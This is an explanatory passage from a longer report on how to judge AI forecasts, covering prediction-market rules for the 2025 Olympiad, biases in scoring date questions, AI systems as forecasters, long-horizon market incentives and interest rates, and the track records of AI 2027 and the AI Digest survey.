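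In early 2025, one trader on Manifold argued that OpenAI's o3-mini should be able to settle the market by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Another, Eric Neyman, replied that the AI had to exist before the contest, and bet 10,000 mana on "no". Christiano eventually said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

Christiano later posted a much longer set of rules on Manifold. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and got no partial credit. Its makers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He said he would have given a "much much higher" probability if any past contest had counted. He added that if Yudkowsky claimed victory with an attempt from late 2025, the two of them hadn't been predicting the same event.

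Other markets on the same contest came out differently:

- The Mathematical Olympiad answer in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved "yes".
- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no", because the winning models were not available to the public.
- Polymarket's contract relied on two outside prize competitions to confirm the win. The last trades listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* valued "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar.
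- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires an open-source system, so neither company's result could settle it.

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on outside prize organisers, and around April 2025 a "yes" cost 30 cents. Manifold prices had been above 80% earlier that year, but much of the gap probably came from differences in the rules rather than disagreement about AI. Anyone who scores platforms on their Olympiad forecasts therefore has to decide which version of the question to use.

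#### How much one result can show

A simple way to measure the evidence for one forecaster over another is to divide the probabilities they gave to what happened. The experts gave the gold medal 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so someone who had trusted both groups equally would now trust the experts about 3.7 times as much (8.6 / 2.3) on this sort of question. Christiano applied the same rule to his bet with Yudkowsky, in which he gave an AI gold 8% and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's weight would double relative to Christiano's. If none did, Christiano's would grow by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% / 84%). Christiano agreed with a commenter that people should update less than this, since neither man had studied the question carefully.

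Luck also played a part, since both systems scored exactly the 35 points needed for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a slightly less favorable set of problems, the same systems could have missed gold, and the people who had said 2.3% would have looked right. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and none did.

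### Why a good average doesn't carry over to AGI dates

Even an excellent average score on AI questions would be weak evidence that a platform's AGI date is accurate, for reasons that have little to do with its users' skill.

The most obvious difference is the time horizon. The AI questions behind the 2.5% calculation had a median length of 77 days, whereas in mid-2026 Metaculus's median for a "general AI system" was more than four years away. A forecaster can do well over 77 days by assuming that things will stay much as they are, without having any special insight into longer-range questions. The answer over four years depends on whether current methods keep working, how much companies invest and whether AI speeds up its own development.

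#### Early arrivals resolve first

Date questions create a subtler problem, because the questions about milestones that arrive early resolve first. In an invented example, a crowd forecasts 40 AI milestones, gives each a 25% chance of arriving within three years, and is exactly right. Three years later, about ten of the milestones have arrived, all before the crowd's lower quartile, and the other 30 or so questions are still open. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will wrongly conclude that the crowd badly underestimates the pace of AI progress.

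The outside analysis of Metaculus ran into this problem. Across all 41 date questions about AI, the crowd had expected things to happen slightly too soon, although the sample was too small to be sure. It had given seven of the questions at least an even chance of resolving by the time of the analysis, and only three of those had. Seven questions had resolved in total, six of them earlier than the crowd's median and five earlier than its lower quartile. Those resolved questions alone would suggest that the crowd had seriously underestimated AI progress.

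The same caution applies to a more recent Metaculus question about the informatics contest, qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022). The community date was 28 November 2025 and the question resolved as 3 February 2025, so the forecast was almost ten months too late. But a list of resolved date questions will always contain many milestones that arrived earlier than forecast, because those running late aren't on it yet.

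Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have a milder form of the problem. "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve "no" until 2030 is over. A fair test uses only questions whose deadlines have passed.

#### AI questions share causes

A new training method or a jump in investment can settle a dozen AI questions at once. If forecasters failed to foresee it, they will be wrong on all of them, which is closer to making one mistake than twelve.

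There is a standard formula for how much this matters. If the scores on any two of $n$ questions have a correlation of $r$, their average is about as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent questions. Nobody has measured $r$ for the 64 yes-or-no questions in the 2023 analysis. If it were 0.1 (an invented figure, and not a high one), they would be worth 64 / 7.3, or about nine independent questions.

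In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four of the AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute lists, by factors of between two and four. If the results were independent, those factors can be multiplied together, and the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. The ratio is closer to 3 to 1 if all four results reflect a single surprise about how fast language models would improve.

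Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasting experts disagree about what the underestimates of 2022 to 2026 mean for future forecasts. Some regard them as one big correlated failure and expect forecasts to become more accurate. Others think the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly for AI because progress follows from larger models and more computing power. If the second group is right, today's AGI dates could contain the same error. The resolved questions can't show which group is right, because both explanations predict the same run of misses.

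The errors have also changed direction. Forecasts on the older Metaculus questions tended to predict progress too early, while the more recent misses have mostly predicted it too late. Someone who had used the older record to push AI dates later would have made their forecasts worse.

### AI systems as forecasters

The case that AI systems now match top human forecasters rests mainly on two sets of results from 2026. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on current events, for the first time. AIs also took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

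*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own tests up to May, found that a team of the site's best forecasters had outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons, though the gap in one could have been due to chance. It also described most earlier claims that AI had caught up as doubtful, because they rested on questions that had already resolved. A system can easily pick up the answer to an old question from its training data or from a misdated search result.

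A cup win doesn't fully rebut that evidence, because the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and luck matters a lot over one season. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches but also describes AI as now close to human performance.

The other main evidence is ForecastBench, where the Forecasting Research Institute scores AI systems on questions that are unresolved when the systems answer them. The questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from platforms such as Manifold and Metaculus. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters'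 median on the platform questions.

One good objection to this is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest here, but the institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

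The other objection is more relevant to timelines. On the platform questions, forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared their scores with what they would have scored by copying that price. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August, 442 had done worse, and none had reliably done better after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. An AI can therefore do very well on these questions by staying near the price, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an AGI market's price is right.

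Much less is known about longer horizons. The resolved questions on ForecastBench lean towards the shortest ones, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, and the Metaculus Cup covers only four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thought human judgement still had an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly. The evidence on humans is thin too. A 2015 study described in the same article found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, but 300 days is still less than a year. The only study of forecasts over 25 years that Astral Codex Ten mentions is of human forecasters.

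AI forecasters don't seem to have special insight into AI either. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten cites this forecast as an example of both groups repeatedly underestimating AI progress.

### Finding the right comparison class

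A platform's overall score combines AI questions with questions about elections, sport and share prices. To judge a particular AGI forecast, such as the November 2030 median on Metaculus's "general AI system" question, it is better to check the platform's record on a smaller set of questions that resemble it in subject, time horizon and type.

1. **Describe the forecast.** The subject is what AI can do, which excludes questions about laws, funding or the number of papers. The horizon is about four years. The type is a date question, and it depends on several tests that one system has to pass.
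2. **Collect the questions by when they opened.** Include the ones that are still open, and count how many the crowd expected to have resolved by now. This avoids the bias towards early arrivals.
3. **Use forecasts from the right distance.** For a four-year horizon, that means what the crowd believed about four years before the answer was due. Its forecast from the final month is irrelevant.
4. **Group questions with a common cause.** Five benchmarks that fell to the same new model should count as little more than one.
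5. **Compare with a simple rule.** In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse on average than a formula that just extended the current trend, as Forecasting Research Institute found. If a crowd can't beat a trend line, the trend line deserves at least as much weight.
6. **If too few questions remain, relax one requirement at a time.** Look at AI questions with shorter horizons, then at long questions on other subjects, and see whether they agree.

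The older Metaculus figures include almost no questions in the reference class for this example. Only one AI question had a forecast from three years before it resolved, and none had one from five years before. Shortening the horizon to one year gives 13 AI questions, on which the crowd did no better than guessing 50%. Including other subjects gives 57 questions at three years, on which the crowd did fairly well, and eight at five years, on which it did badly.

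These results suggest that the range around the 2030 median is too narrow, but they don't justify moving the median in either direction. The crowd gives a 50% chance to a date between March 2028 and October 2036. Since only two of 16 earlier answers landed between the crowd's quartiles, it seems sensible to lower that chance somewhat and give more probability to dates before and after that range.

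## Allowing for incentives when a question may take years to resolve

A market price or a community median can differ from what informed people believe, because traders and forecasters also respond to what they stand to gain. On an AGI question, they may wait years for a reward, and the arrival of AGI could change what the reward is worth.

### What waiting does to a price

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI within five years. A contract that pays $1 at the end of the five years if AGI has arrived will pay her 60 cents on average. If she can earn 5% a year elsewhere, 47 cents invested today would also grow to 60 cents by then, so she will pay at most 47 cents for the contract. To bet against AGI, she would buy a "no" contract, which will pay 40 cents on average and is worth 31 cents to her today. "No" costs 31 cents or less only when "yes" costs at least 69 cents. At any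 "yes" price between 47 and 69 cents, she does better by leaving her money where it is.

For a trader who believes the probability is $p$, can earn a return of $r$ a year elsewhere and has to wait $T$ years, the range of prices that invites no trade is

$$\frac{p}{(1+r)^T} \;<\; \text{price} \;<\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{(1+r)^T}$$

If everyone in the market agreed with her, the price could stay at 48 or 68 cents and nobody would have a reason to correct it. Fees and risk aversion widen the range further.

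When an event is unlikely, the range of prices at which a trader won't bet is lopsided. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance within five years will buy "yes" below 4 cents but will buy "no" only if "yes" costs more than about 26 cents, because betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small gain. Prices that are too high therefore last longer than prices that are too low. The reverse is true for very likely events, so a long wait for resolution tends to push prices towards 50%. In a set of contracts on AGI arriving by different years, AGI would look too likely by the early years and not likely enough by the late ones. The year in which the price crosses 50% would hardly move, so the median is more trustworthy than the extremes.

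Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found this pattern in real trades. Prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before a market closed, but when the event was far off, they were too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones. With more than 100 days to go, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points.

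A more recent simulation found a much smaller effect. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, set up markets with ten AI traders each, who could also put their money into a savings account or shares. When the time to payout rose from four days to two years, the average pricing error grew by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 predicted by theory. But the share of their wealth that traders held in the market fell from 75% to 17%.

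The fall in participation is probably the better guide to AGI markets. Each simulated trader saw 200 random draws that nearly revealed the true probability, and nobody has information that good about AGI. Maresca also left out cautious traders because they had rarely taken part in trial runs, and a long wait would deter them most.

### Which platforms pay interest or lend

A platform can shrink the no-trade range by paying interest on bets. In December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to US users with an average balance of at least $250. The table shows the effect on the invented trader who puts the probability at 60% and can earn 5% elsewhere. We assume she earns interest on the price she paid, but Kalshi calculates it on the position's current value.

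| Years until resolution | No interest: buys "yes" below / "no" above | 3.5% interest: buys "yes" below / "no" above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 / 62 cents | 59 / 61 cents |
| 2 | 54 / 64 cents | 58 / 61 cents |
| 5 | 47 / 69 cents | 55 / 63 cents |
| 10 | 37 / 75 cents | 50 / 66 cents |

If the platform paid the full 5% interest, the range would disappear. In Maresca's simulation, paying interest removed about 83% of the extra pricing error and raised the traders' share of wealth in the market back to 62%.

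Other platforms offer weaker incentives for AGI questions. In March 2026 Polymarket was paying 4%, but only on 13 political and geopolitical markets, none about AI. Manifold briefly paid 5% around the start of 2026. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) explains that the site dropped the payments partly because users were creating fake markets to collect them.

Manifold also lends mana against open bets. Under the scheme described in Zero Expectation's *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, the site lends traders 1% of their remaining stake each day, interest-free, and takes the money back when the market resolves. The article argues that this barely helps. In its example, a trader who discounts the future by 1% a day bets 100 mana on a coin flip that resolves in a week. The wait costs the trader 6.8 mana without loans and 6.6 with them.

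One week is too short to show how loans affect AGI markets, because they return less than 7% of the stake in that time but would return 97% after a year. Unlimited free loans would therefore remove most of the cost of a five-year bet. But in January 2026, Manifold capped a user's total loans at their net worth and loans on any one market at 5% of their net worth. One trader pointed out that a cap on total borrowing pushes people towards short-term markets, where they can reuse the money sooner. Another had raised the minimum profit they would accept on a bet from 1.8% to 4% when free loans became unavailable.

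Loans that charge interest are less useful here. They free up money for other bets, but they narrow the no-trade range only if borrowing costs less than the trader could earn elsewhere. Manifold's margin loans cost 0.03% a day, which compounds to almost 12% a year. For Polymarket users, an outside company, Gondor, planned to start lending against whole portfolios in September 2026, according to The Block's *Gondor v1 to let users borrow against their entire Polymarket portfolio* (2026). A Kalshi affiliate obtained a licence for margin trading in March, but Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) reports that the company still needed regulators to approve its rule changes.

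Even generous interest may not attract the best traders, whose opinions would improve the price most. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a post by a Manifold user, argues that good bettors expect to make money on other bets, and interest doesn't change that. If the trader in the example could make 20% a year on short-term markets, then without interest she would buy "yes" only below 24 cents and "no" only above 84.

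### What a payout is worth after AGI

The trader also has to consider what her winnings will be worth to her. Suppose, for illustration, that she expects AGI to make everyone so well off that an extra dollar would be worth only half as much to her as it is now. Ignoring the five-year wait, a "yes" contract gives her a 60% chance of a dollar that would be worth 50 cents to her, so its expected value is 30 cents. But a dollar she keeps would also lose half its value if AGI arrives, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1, or 70 cents. She will therefore pay at most 30/70 of a dollar, or about 43 cents, for the contract.

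If $w$ is the value of a dollar after AGI compared with its value without AGI, the highest price is

$$\frac{pw}{pw + (1-p)}$$

When the five-year wait is included again, she would buy "yes" below 34 cents and "no" above 55. At 58 cents, she would bet against AGI even though she thinks it is more likely than the price implies.

Interest on stakes doesn't fix this, because it compensates only for waiting. If she expected AGI to kill everyone, $w$ would be zero and she would pay nothing for "yes", however certain she was.

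Money may also matter more after AGI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over paid work and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. If a dollar were worth twice as much in that world, the same 60% belief would support a price of 75 cents. Nobody knows the right value of $w$, so there is no standard correction for AGI market prices.

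### The argument from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used similar reasoning in 2023 to look for investors' beliefs about AI in the bond market, which is much larger than any prediction market and doesn't need a definition of AGI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to persuade anyone to lend. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version, derives the same prediction from standard theory. In simplified form, the real interest rate is

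$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% a year adds six percentage points to the interest rate.

Real interest rates at maturities of 30 to 50 years were low in 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

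Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Someone who expects to afford more of what they already buy has a reason to spend now, but someone who expects AI to produce valuable new treatments might save for them. People might also ignore the chance of extinction when they save, since their savings matter only if they survive. Maresca's model of competition for wealth, however, supports the original argument, because it also predicts higher rates before AI arrives.

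The most direct evidence complicates the argument further. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026, extending a 2025 version) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus's AGI date moved earlier. The simple theory predicts that good news about AI would raise yields.

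Under that theory, the falls mean that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations compatible with optimism about AI. The gains might go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. Or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, an idea that The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* develops. In a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone could download.

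Investors seem to respond to news about AI. But if the same news can push interest rates up or down, low rates are weak evidence that AGI will arrive late, and the bond market can't provide a date to compare with Metaculus's forecast of 2030.

### The cost of attention on Metaculus

Metaculus users don't tie up money, so the no-trade range doesn't apply to them, but an AGI question offers little reward for their attention. The site averages scores over a question's whole life. If a better forecast raises a user's average score by 20 points during only the last year of a ten-year question, their final score rises by two points. The same effort on a question that closes next month would earn its full reward almost immediately.

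Many users therefore forecast once and never return. Metaculus uses a published formula that gives older forecasts less weight. It ranks users' latest forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the forecast in position $n$ a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts have half of the total weight, and the oldest 950 have practically none. The total number of forecasters therefore greatly overstates how many people meaningfully influence the predicted date.

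The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. On a neglected question, even the newest forecasts may be a year old and still count in full. That could explain why the community forecast on the MMLU question still included dates that had already passed.

The 60 most recent forecasters may also differ from everyone else. They probably follow AI more closely, which should make their forecasts more accurate, but they may also be more easily excited by a new model. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away has little reason to check the question every month, and if such people drop out, the median will move earlier without any new evidence. This is conjecture, and the benefit of following AI closely could well outweigh the two biases.

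How much people would value rewards after AGI could affect Metaculus forecasts too. A user who thinks the probability of AGI is 60%, but would care half as much about points in a world with AGI, gets the most expected value from the logarithmic score by entering 43%, as in the market example. However, people who forecast for enjoyment or reputation are unlikely to do this calculation, so the effect is probably small.

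### Thin markets, manipulation and who takes part

There are well-documented cases of people interfering with prediction markets, though not with AGI ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes several:

- A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on a research institute's map. Hours before the deadline, the map wrongly showed the town as captured, and the contract paid "yes". The institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a staff member.
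- Coinbase's chief executive ended an earnings call by reading out words that traders had bet on him saying. He later called it trolling.
- Traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US pushed a false "yes" through Polymarket's voting system while its staff were out of the office.

The Coinbase case is the most relevant to AI, because Kalshi's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI also depends on what a company chooses to say. In a different kind of case, one trader made $1 million by getting 22 of 23 questions about Google searches right, almost certainly with inside information. Astral Codex Ten argues that such trading hurts other traders but helps anyone who reads the price. It also notes that the scandals are few compared with the number of markets resolved each month, about a thousand on Polymarket and five thousand on Kalshi.

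There is less evidence that people move prices to shape public opinion. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) refers to reported attempts concerning elections, wars and climate events. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with stakes in AI companies could distort prices in AGI markets to influence the debate about timelines, but give no examples.

Manipulating the price would be fairly easy, however. If every other trader in the five-year market put the probability at 60%, a manipulator could push the price from 48 to 68 cents and nobody would profit from pushing it back. In a market that resolved the next day, the same trade would attract people willing to take the other side. Maresca cites an experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi in which the effects of manipulation lasted a long time, especially in markets with little trading.

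Sarma and colleagues also worry that the platforms attract an unrepresentative group of technologists. People who expect AGI soon are probably more eager to bet on it. But an unrepresentative group isn't necessarily less accurate. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did, so replacing technical users with a cross-section of the public might make the forecasts worse.

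### Shorter questions and chained markets

The simplest remedy is to ask about an event that will resolve sooner. If a market resolves in six months and pays no interest on stakes, a trader who puts the probability at 60% will buy "yes" when it is priced below 59 cents and "no" when "yes" is priced above 61. The payout also usually comes before AGI, while a dollar still has its ordinary value. But a market price for a milestone next summer is only useful to readers who know what that milestone implies about AGI, which the price doesn't show.

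Traders are willing to leave money in prediction markets for weeks or months. *Prediction Market Open Interest Hits $1B* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the total value of open positions passed $1 billion in April 2026 as more money stayed in these slower contracts. An AGI question would still tie up money for far longer.

A chained market is meant to give traders quick payouts on a distant question. This year's contract pays the probability implied by next year's market price, next year's contract pays based on the price the year after, and so on. Only the last contract's payout depends directly on whether AGI has arrived. Traders get their money back every year, usually before AGI has arrived.

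The weakness of a chain of yearly contracts is that each one rewards traders for predicting the next one's price, which may be wrong. Suppose the price is 40 cents and a trader is sure the true chance is 60%. If she expects the price to rise to 44 cents within a year, she can expect to make 10% by buying. If she expects other traders to stay at 40 cents, she has no reason to buy, however good her evidence is. To profit from the full error, she would have to keep buying each year's contract until the chain ends, which brings back the wait the chain was supposed to remove.

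In an ordinary market, a trader can already sell after a year if she can find a buyer. A chain of markets adds a guaranteed way to exit at the market price, which is valuable where few people trade. The chain works best when the last market is only a few years away and traders expect errors to shrink steadily.

Astral Codex Ten has proposed a related secondary market, in which traders bet on another market's price on the day before an election. It is meant to separate the effect of a decision from other influences, so it doesn't address the problem of waiting.

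### Signs that a price is informative

The time left until resolution is the easiest thing to check. If a market pays no interest and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the no-trade range on a one-year question is about five cents wide, so readers can take a price of 60 cents fairly literally. On a ten-year question the range is almost 40 cents wide, so a move from 45 to 55 cents may mean very little.

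Trading volume is useful if it is recent, but a large lifetime total may come from a burst of interest three years ago. Better measures are how much money it would take to move the price by five points today and whether the price recovers after a large bet. The equivalent on Metaculus is the number of people who have updated their forecasts in the past month or two. If 200 have done so since the last important AI news, the median reflects current opinion, but if only five have, it may mostly reflect what people thought before the news.

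Agreement between platforms is most convincing when their incentives differ. Metaculus users have no money at stake, Manifold traders can't cash out their winnings, and Kalshi pays interest on real money. If all three showed similar odds for the same event by the same date, locked-up capital alone probably wouldn't explain the agreement. All three could still be wrong for the same reason, because many people use several platforms, read each other's forecasts and wonder what a prize would be worth to them after AGI.

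## Judging whether a forecaster has an established record on AI

Journalists often describe someone who gives an AI timeline as a forecaster with a strong record. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what the person predicted, who scored the predictions and how well other people did on the same questions.

### What counts as a record

A prediction needs a date, and it has to be precise enough for a stranger to check. The predictions by named people and companies collected in *2025 in AI predictions* vary in how well they meet this standard. A commentator who writes as Teortaxes predicted that at least one Chinese company would credibly show off hundreds of robots at the Spring Festival Gala on 16 February 2026, or within a week of it. People could argue about "credibly", but the answer was going to be fairly clear by the end of the month. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype,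 predicted that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product", but he didn't say how many sales would prove him wrong.

The record also has to include the misses. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review run by an investor, reports 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the 59 predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions. That is a success rate of 53%, or 59% with half credit for partial hits. Giving half credit matters more for the ten predictions from 2025, which included two hits and five partial hits. It raises their score from 20% to 45%.

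It is still hard to say whether 53% is good. According to the review, a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. Getting 53% right is remarkable if a well-informed outsider would have given each event a 20% chance, but poor if the outsider would have said 60%. A record therefore needs a baseline, such as a simple trend line or other people's forecasts on the same questions, and it is much more useful if the forecaster gave probabilities.

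Few people have a record like this on AI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains many numerical predictions, so it is unusually easy to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They converted each numerical result into a speed, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

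The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

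Lifland and Kokotajlo had to make several choices that affected the grade. They averaged within categories first, so that a category with many predictions would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction scored 84%. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. That is the fairer grade for what readers saw in 2025, but the comparison with a central run of their 2025 model, which gave 1.04, is better evidence about the model.

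Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, though an outside grader might have been stricter. For example, the scenario described coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They doubted that this was especially common but considered the prediction right in spirit, because people were using agents more autonomously. Still, they chose the less flattering average as their headline result and published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction, so anyone who disagrees can redo the calculation.

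In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between August 2027 and December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

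However, the scenario's accuracy is an imperfect measure of its writers' accuracy as forecasters. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. The team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, so they expected progress somewhat slower than the scenario. The 2025 chapters are also the least distinctive part of *AI 2027*. Plenty of people who expected better coding agents in 2025 did not expect superintelligence two years later, so the first year's results do little to distinguish the two views.

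Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes the future year by year, and admirers credit it with foreseeing models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. Those hits are impressive, but the scenario doesn't give a probability for each event, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it, and admirers naturally quote the parts that came true. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and this scenario is famous partly because its predictions held up well.

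### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

A survey by the website AI Digest allows a fairer comparison because hundreds of people answered the same questions. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). All eleven questions were optional. Five were about benchmark scores, four about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, one about revenue and one about public concern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

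| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
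| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench, and the revenue forecast was far too low. The median respondent gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% to increases in three of OpenAI's risk ratings, and all three increases happened. (OpenAI dropped the fourth category.) Those forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to show much.

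Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven numerical questions, an average of about 77% of the ranges contained it, though only 58% did on the revenue question. Overall, these ranges were much better calibrated than the narrow ones on the older Metaculus questions.

Several well-known forecasters took part. Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. Lifland reports in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that his colleagues Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. He kept his own entry anonymous because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

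Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher behind the term TED-AI, reportedly came second. Twyman's blog post *The Good News* quotes a description of him as the second-most accurate AI forecaster of 2025 out of hundreds. The description fits this survey, but Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project don't mention his rank in their write-ups, so this claim has weaker support than the others.

The overall ranks compare people who had different information. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Kokotajlo, who ranked 41st out of 413 overall, answered before the announcement and ranked eighth among the 138 people who did so.

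Cotra also answered before o3, on 13 December 2024. In Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed her forecasts and found she had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also expected revenue of about $17 billion, and writes that she "completely bombed" that question. She later realised that she had just multiplied the survey's starting figure, which may have been too low. If the true figure was $6.4 billion, as a friend of hers thought, the same multiple would have given about $24 billion.

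This is more useful than her rank alone because it separates a mistake in her reasoning from a possible mistake in her data. It also shows that someone can come third out of 413 with some large errors, because the others made them too. Cotra also published forecasts for the end of 2026, which anyone can check in January 2027. She gave a median of $110 billion for the same three companies' annualised revenue, and an 80% chance that it would be below $300 billion. She gave near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance.

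The survey is least helpful on the question most readers care about, which is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Half of the respondents expected it by 2030, in the stricter sense of covering every task. Lifland notes that their good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest the world is on track for that date. But respondents with later timelines forecast the benchmarks equally well, or very slightly better, so the same argument would support their dates too.

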